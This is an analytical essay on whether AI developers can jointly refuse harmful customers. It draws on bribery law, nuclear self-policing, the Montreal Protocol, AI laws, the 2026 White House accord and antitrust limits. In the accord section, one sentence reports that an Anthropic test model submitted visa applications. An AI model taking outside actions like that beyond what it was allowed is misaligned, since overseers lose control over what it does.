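In the mid-1970s more than 400 American companies admitted making questionable payments abroad. Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which made it a crime to bribe foreign officials to win business. No other major exporter had such a law, and Germany and France let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxes. If an American company refused to pay a bribe, a foreign rival could pay instead, so the refusal might not reduce corruption.

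Estimates of what this cost American companies vary widely. When Congress's auditors surveyed large companies in 1981, more than 30% of those that did business abroad said they had lost business because of the law. In 1995 the Commerce Department said it knew of almost 100 recent contracts, worth $45 billion, in which foreign bribery had put American bidders at a disadvantage. Both figures rely heavily on claims by companies or officials who wanted foreign competitors to face the same rules, and a company that loses a contract may prefer to blame a bribe.

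Studies of trade and investment data disagree about whether the 1977 American law against foreign bribery hurt American business. John Graham found in 1984 that American exporters had not lost market share in countries where bribery was common. James Hines's "Forbidden Payment" (1995) found that after 1977 American business grew unusually slowly in more corrupt countries, as measured by investment, joint ventures and aircraft exports. But Shang-Jin Wei's "How Taxing Is Corruption on International Investors?" (2000) found that American investors avoided corrupt countries no more than other investors did. Some companies probably lost important contracts because of the law, especially in industries such as aircraft where governments are major buyers, but the evidence for a large loss across the economy is weak.

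### The OECD convention

In 1988 Congress asked the president to seek an agreement on foreign bribery with the other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The members signed the Anti-Bribery Convention in December 1997, and it took effect in 1999. Each member must make it a crime to bribe foreign officials. Members take turns reviewing one another's laws and prosecutions and publish the results. A government that fails a review faces more reviews and bad publicity, but no fine.

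The best evidence that the convention changed conduct comes from Vietnam. Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky (2018) used surveys of foreign companies there, with a method that let managers admit to bribery without identifying themselves. Managers saw a list of activities and reported only how many their company had engaged in. A randomly chosen half saw a list that also included bribery, so the difference between the two groups' average answers gave the share of companies that bribed. After the OECD began a tougher round of reviews in 2010, bribery fell among companies from member countries compared with companies from elsewhere.

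That comparison would also look favourable if companies from countries outside the convention had started bribing more. In a later paper with Terrence Chapman and Scott Wolford (2021), Jensen and Malesky found evidence that some did. These companies could win more business by bribing once their rivals had stopped. China and India, two of the largest exporters, have not joined the convention.

Alvaro Cuervo-Cazurra (2008) found that American investors became more cautious about corrupt countries only after the convention, although their own law was twenty years older. One explanation is that companies or prosecutors took the law more seriously once rivals faced similar rules. However, the study measured investment, and less investment in a corrupt country isn't the same as less bribery.

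Enforcement has been uneven. In 2022 the campaign group Transparency International judged that only two of 47 major exporters, the United States and Switzerland, were actively enforcing their laws. In 2006 Britain dropped an investigation into BAE, its largest weapons company, over arms sales to Saudi Arabia, after the Saudis threatened to stop sharing intelligence on terrorism. The other members criticised Britain, which passed a much stricter law in 2010. That year BAE pleaded guilty in an American court to related charges of making false statements, and paid $400 million.

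American prosecutors could pursue BAE because the law covers many foreign companies that use American banks or markets. Sarah Kaczmarek and Abraham Newman (2011) found that countries whose companies had faced such cases were about twenty times more likely to start enforcing their own bribery laws. On this evidence, the convention depended more on one powerful member's willingness to prosecute any country's companies than on members' reviews of one another.

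On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered a 180-day pause on new investigations under the 1977 US law, arguing that the law put American companies at a disadvantage against rivals that still paid bribes. Companies had made the same argument before 1997, but most of those rivals' governments had since banned bribery too. During the pause, the Justice Department dropped many of its open cases. In June 2025 it resumed enforcement under narrower guidelines that gave priority to cases involving drug cartels or harm to identifiable American competitors.

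The pause affected prosecutions much sooner than it could have affected bribery. The law remained in force, and because prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, a later administration could still prosecute bribes paid during the pause. Britain, France and Switzerland announced a joint anti-corruption taskforce in March 2025, so these governments did not follow the American example. Bribes usually come to light years after they are paid, so it is hard to tell how many companies took advantage of the pause.

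### Nuclear power operators

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Other operators realised that one more accident anywhere could close all their plants, and within nine months they had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), to which every American operator belongs. *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's 1994 history of the institute, takes its title from this shared risk. American law adds to the risk by making all operators contribute if the cost of an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance. They can owe more than $150 million for each reactor.

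About every two years, a team that includes staff from other operators spends a couple of weeks at each plant, watching people work. INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5, whereas Responsible Care had its members grade themselves. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but its president reveals them to the chief executives at an annual meeting, so the head of a badly run company has to face colleagues who could suffer for its mistakes. The industry's insurer requires plants to belong to INPO and takes the grades into account when it sets premiums.

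The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) cannot close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can. Rees describes how INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect until 1987, when the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's recovery plans were inadequate, and its two most senior executives soon left.

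The industry's emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves part of the credit, but the regulator also became stricter after 1979, and operators had a commercial reason to improve, since a reactor earns nothing while shut down. Inspection can also miss serious damage. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had been developing for years, and neither INPO nor the regulator had noticed it.

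INPO was also easier to set up than a similar body would be in most industries, because American power companies mostly had local monopolies and a careful operator did not lose customers to a careless one. The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a similar body for offshore drilling, but noted that oil companies compete with each other and are more reluctant to share information. INPO shows how companies can police a shared danger, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would keep refusing a profitable customer whom a rival wanted to serve.

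### Trade limits in the Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. A country that stayed out could have let others protect the ozone layer while its own factories took over their CFC business. To prevent this, the treaty banned members from importing CFCs from non-members, and later from exporting to them. Members also stopped importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, from non-members. These restrictions did not apply to non-members that could prove they kept to the treaty's limits.

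In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argues that these limits changed what each country wanted to do. A simplified version of his argument shows how. Suppose there are 101 similar countries. Giving up CFCs costs each one 20, and losing trade with any one country costs 1. Ignore the small benefit a country gets from its own cuts. If k of the other 100 countries have joined, the next country faces these costs:

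cost of joining = 20 + (100 − k)

cost of staying out = k

Every country prefers to join once k is above 60, because joining then costs less than staying out, and prefers to stay out when k is below 60. Without the trade limits, joining would cost 20 and staying out would cost nothing, however many others had joined.

The difficulty is getting more than 60 countries to join. The treaty dealt with this by taking effect only once at least 11 countries, representing two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it, so each could join without fear of being left in a small group. From 1990, rich members also paid poorer members' extra costs. In the example, a payment of 20 lowers the tipping point from 60 countries to 50.

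Barrett also explains that outsiders could believe the threat because members had their own reason to keep the limits. Without them, imports from outside would have undone the members' cuts and taken business from their manufacturers. Trade sanctions are usually less credible because they hurt the countries that impose them, which gives those countries a reason to lift them.

Every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. South Korea first expanded its CFC production, then joined in 1992 after realising what it would lose if it couldn't sell to members, according to Duncan Brack's 1996 study of the treaty's trade rules. China and India joined after rich countries promised money, so the trade limits weren't the only reason countries joined.

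Ozone was also an unusually favourable case. Barrett cites an American government estimate that the cuts would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits even if no other country acted, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The United States, the largest consumer of CFCs, therefore had good reason to refuse them whatever other countries did. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes, which they could sell at higher prices once CFCs were banned.

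The treaty still had gaps. Developing countries got ten extra years, during which their factories could legally make CFCs that smugglers sold in the United States and Europe. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back. Air samples had revealed a breach missing from official reports, but an export control group has no comparable check because air samples can't reveal the secret sale of a furnace.

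### The part that governments played

These bodies can do much of their work without legal power, because members can voluntarily agree on definitions, warn each other about a customer and inspect each other's work. Penalties have depended far more on the state. An Italian manufacturer that ships a furnace without a licence may be prosecuted, because Italy has written the group's list into its own law. American courts fined companies that bribed, customs officers stopped shipments of CFCs, and a regulator could close nuclear plants, while INPO could only criticise them.

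State power worked best against companies. When the Russian government decided to ship fuel to India, or the British government to drop the BAE case, no higher authority could overrule it. Other members needed something they could withhold. The Montreal Protocol let members withhold trade, and American prosecutors could threaten foreign companies' access to American markets. The Nuclear Suppliers Group could only protest, since Russia was one of the sellers and had little need to buy from the others.

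## Attempts to set a common standard among AI developers

AI developers have made several joint promises since 2023, and governments have turned some of them into law. Most of the promises concern catastrophic risks and model testing. No public agreement among AI developers covers what a company should do about a customer that a rival has refused, although the export groups' no-undercut rules cover the equivalent situation for governments.

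### Promises made in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included having outsiders test their models before release and protecting the models' trained parameters against theft. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. A company that stayed out or broke its word risked little beyond criticism, and most of the promises were too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them.

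*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, used public disclosures to score how well all sixteen companies had kept their commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. The average for protecting model parameters against theft was only 17%, though this may partly reflect secrecy, since some companies may have had good security but withheld the details to avoid helping thieves.

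At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries each promised to publish the level of risk they considered intolerable by February 2025. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. Several signatories, including the French developer Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai), missed the deadline and faced no consequences.

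The Seoul commitments let each company choose its own thresholds, and no organisation is responsible for judging whether a company has kept to them. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause, nobody had the authority to decide whether it was still keeping the promise it made in Seoul.

### What the law requires

Three sets of rules now cover the largest developers, or soon will: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

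| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | Due on 1 January 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Strictest duties apply to | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Much the same developers | Models on the EU market, generally those trained with more than 10^25 operations |
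| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Power to keep a model off the market | None | None | The European Commission can restrict or recall it |

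California's SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers choose what to promise in the framework, but the state can fine them for breaking those promises. They can also weaken the framework at any time, provided they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Developers can therefore still lower their standards to compete.

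SB 53 requires a developer that releases a new frontier model to publish any generally applicable restrictions on its use. If Cedar trained and released such a model without a rule about exploiting distress, anyone could see the omission by comparing its list with Alder's. Developers probably don't have to publish special terms for a single customer, like those Anthropic once gave the Pentagon.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

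The EU goes beyond disclosure and requires developers of the most capable models to reduce the risks they find. Most large developers have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply. Signatories may proceed with a model only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Developers that don't sign must still obey the law and show in some other way that they do. The rules apply to any company that wants access to the EU market, wherever it is based.

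None of these three sets of rules specifies which customers a developer must refuse. Another part of the EU's AI Act does ban particular uses, and it includes the new prohibition on nudification tools. Since February 2025 it has also banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation, if this distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. That ban might well cover calls that press distressed debtors. If it does, Alder, Birch and Cedar must all turn down the debt collector's European business, so refusing on principle no longer puts Alder at a disadvantage there. In the United States, a 1977 law forbids debt collectors to harass people, but it doesn't regulate the companies that supply their AI.

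Congress may override the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would do so for three years. One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. According to Khan (2026), OpenAI wants a national framework that would instead write recent and pending state laws into federal law. A uniform rule would bind every American supplier equally, but if Congress blocked the state laws without replacing them, developers could go back to promises that nobody enforces.

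### The proposals of 2026

The federal government's safety checks are voluntary. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers to share safety test results. In June 2026 he signed an order inviting developers to submit their most capable models for review before release, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes.

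In July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation funded by stockbrokers. American law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join the authority, and a government agency approves its rules. It can fine brokers or expel them, which ends their business with the public.

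Rubio-Licht reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026) that Hassabis's essay led to talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a body that would test advanced models before release. The three companies could set up such a body themselves, but without a law they could not make a fourth company join, or keep it from selling a model that failed the tests.

The reported talks were about testing models rather than choosing customers. But FINRA requires brokers to find out who their customers are, so an AI body could eventually adopt a similar rule.

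In September an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning of the danger AI posed to humanity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay on slowing the most advanced development. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes his plan. Developers would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, including an office, a badge and a company laptop. Amodei committed Anthropic to this whatever its rivals did, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The leading companies would then agree, with help from democratic governments, on common safety standards and limits to how fast AI advances.

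Altman's quick response suggests that one developer's voluntary standard can spread, at least when it costs little revenue. Hosting evaluators takes desks and staff time, whereas a developer that refuses a customer loses the whole contract.

Elon Musk wanted rivals to test one another's models, and said that "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" should take part. OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives that would make embedded evaluators compulsory. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, told Rubio-Licht that evaluators cannot change a company's behaviour unless somebody can make it fix the problems they find. According to *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), some people distrust evaluators because of their ties to the industry and because AI researchers share a small pool of funders.

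### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Each company promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the results. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the accord as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" later, and notes that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to.

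The accord had no dates until the six companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. The commitments below come from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The last column covers how an outsider could tell whether a company had met each one.

| Deadline | Commitment | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company announces one |
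| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who it is, if the company gives the name |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Very little, unless the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | Whether the committee met |

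The companies can meet all five deadlines without making their models safer. Each chooses its own auditor and sets its own minimum standards, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had similar weaknesses before it brought in outside checks. Still, an auditor inside each company is more than the 2023 commitments produced, and later rules could build on it.

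The accord also has little to do with refusals. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the planned controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". A model that pressures debtors to pay, as its customer intended, would meet this requirement.

The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no penalties for breaking it or for staying out. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed (Stan, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, 2026). Both companies run cloud services that sell other developers' models, so the accord leaves out an important part of the market.

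The government could also use its power as a large customer to put pressure on companies, as it has already done with Anthropic. Emil Michael, who wrote the memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, is one of the task force's vice chairs. The task force also responds to particular failures. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. But none of this sets a known penalty for a company that breaks the accord.

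Supporters and critics disagree about whether the accord is a first step or a substitute for regulation. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called it only a start, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. The accord will be easier to judge in February, when outsiders can see what the companies published and whether the administration objected to any omissions.

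### Why an agreement to refuse may be illegal

Suppose Alder and Birch both dislike the debt collectors' calls, but each will refuse them only if the other does. They could agree to refuse them together, but that agreement could break American antitrust law.

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose, and judge others by whether they harm competition more than they help it. An agreement among competitors not to deal with someone is a group boycott, and the Supreme Court has often rejected boycotters' claims to be acting on principle. In 1941 it ruled against dress designers who had agreed not to supply shops that sold copies of their designs, although the designers argued the copying was itself wrongful. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding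 by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to accept public safety as a reason for suppressing competition. In 1986 it ruled against dentists who had jointly withheld X-rays from insurers, which they said protected patients.

The refused customer can sue for three times its losses. If doing without the calls costs the debt-collection agency $3 million a year, Alder and Birch could owe it $9 million for each year of their agreement.

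Alder and Birch could reasonably answer that, since 1985, the Supreme Court has accepted that not every joint refusal is automatically illegal. They would also be giving up income, whereas the designers, engineers and dentists were protecting theirs. But a court might not let them defend the agreement by arguing that the calls are harmful, and few companies would want to spend years litigating the question.

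Other forms of cooperation are legally safer. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several, including the first four in this table. The assessments in the second column are based on general antitrust principles because no court has yet ruled on AI developers' safety agreements.

| What developers do together | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Share reports of safety incidents | Low, if they leave out prices and product plans |
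| Test one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 | Low, with the same precaution |
| Write a technical safety standard | Moderate: lower if any company can join and members may depart from it |
| Pause development when a test shows danger | High, because it limits what customers can buy |
| Refuse the same customers | High, because it may be a boycott |
| Ask Congress to ban a use | Very low: the law protects joint lobbying, even for rules that would hurt competitors |

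A developer may also refuse on its own, even if it knows that its rivals have refused and hopes that others will follow. Alder can publish its rule, and Birch can read it and adopt the same one. They run an antitrust risk if they assure each other that they will follow it. Askell and colleagues argue that developers are more likely to behave responsibly when they are confident that others will too, so antitrust law discourages promises that could help. If developers also warned each other about refused customers, as the export groups do through denial notices, a court could treat the warnings as evidence of a boycott.

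White House approval would not necessarily protect AI developers from antitrust liability if they agreed on a common standard. In a 1940 case about oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, the Supreme Court said that officials' tacit approval gave no immunity. Only Congress can grant a dependable exemption.

### The proposed exemption

Felstead argues that fear of an antitrust case can deter developers from cooperating even when it would be legal. In December 2024 the American antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on working with competitors. Anthropic had asked regulators that year to explain what cooperation on safety the law allowed. Felstead proposes either new guidance or legislation modelled on existing laws for joint research and information sharing.

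Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed an antitrust exemption for cooperation on AI safety. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had tried to attach an exemption to that year's defence bill, before the argument over slowing AI made the idea more important.

How much an antitrust exemption would help developers coordinate refusals depends on what it covers. A likely model is a 2015 law that exempts companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats, but expressly does not permit boycotts or the exchange of customer lists. A similar exemption for AI would protect developers that warned each other about a dangerous flaw, but it would not protect Alder and Birch if they refused the debt collectors together.

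In social media posts reported by Huamani and Chan, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption before working on safety. This is clearly true of inviting evaluators, which each company can do by itself. It is less clear for Amodei's limits on speed, because competitors would have to agree on how much to hold back. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) raised this harder case with its contributors in November, asking whether existing law can already distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion.

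### Whether a common standard would protect incumbents

Critics suspect that the largest developers want rules, or an antitrust exemption, to keep out competitors. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected that Amodei's plan would let a few powerful companies in one country decide how fast the technology should advance. He argued that rules for such an important technology should not come from "commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver", as Huamani and Chan reported. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that big American developers are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight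 models threaten their business.

A developer can profit from a rule and still be right that the rule is needed. Self-interest is most suspect when the rule limits speed, since a company in the lead loses least if everyone slows down. It is also suspect when the rule requires expensive procedures, which take a larger share of a small company's revenue. Audits and tests that cost $20 million a year would take 0.04% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but 10% of the revenue of one that earns $200 million. There is less reason to suspect self-interest when the rule requires developers to refuse certain work. Alder, Birch and Cedar would give up income by turning away debt collectors, and a new company could comply just by doing the same.

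Lawmakers can protect small companies by exempting them, as California did with its revenue threshold. But a customer that needs only one willing supplier can then go to a small one. The exemption does little damage when only the most capable models are dangerous, because small companies usually can't afford to train them. For a use like the debt-collection calls, a rule would have to cover small suppliers too and be cheap to follow.

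Meta and Nvidia prefer a loose standard. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg thought of the accord after talking with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner. He circulated a draft, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped gather support. Zuckerberg described it as "an accord that the whole industry could come to". Meta had earlier rejected the EU's code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law. Huang says safety and innovation are compatible. Nvidia sells chips to developers of every size, so it would lose customers if strict rules drove many of them out of business. The two companies' interests may explain why the accord was easy to sign, but a stricter text might have attracted fewer signatures.

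### Suppliers outside American agreements

Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models, and none of them has joined the White House accord. But in December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed an industry alliance's voluntary commitments on testing, security and transparency. These resemble the American commitments of 2023 and are about as hard for outsiders to enforce.

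A strict agreement among American companies could send customers to these suppliers. Mills writes that one commercial pressure against slowing down is the need to keep customers from moving to open-weight models, which some people consider safer as well as cheaper. The EU's law covers Chinese developers that put a model on the EU market, but once people have downloaded the model, regulators have to pursue its users, as with nudify sites.

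Amodei ranks possible agreements with China and other authoritarian governments by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to require tests before release would be harder, and one to set a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. The hardest would slow development as a whole. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that the cooperation a slowdown requires is "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world.

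The United States and China have settled very little so far. In November 2024, Biden and Chinese president Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. A few days later Trump made clear that he wanted nothing more, asking, "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" He sounded more willing after meeting Xi again in Shenzhen in November, when he said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). None of these agreements limits which customers a developer in either country may serve, or which models it may release for anyone to download.
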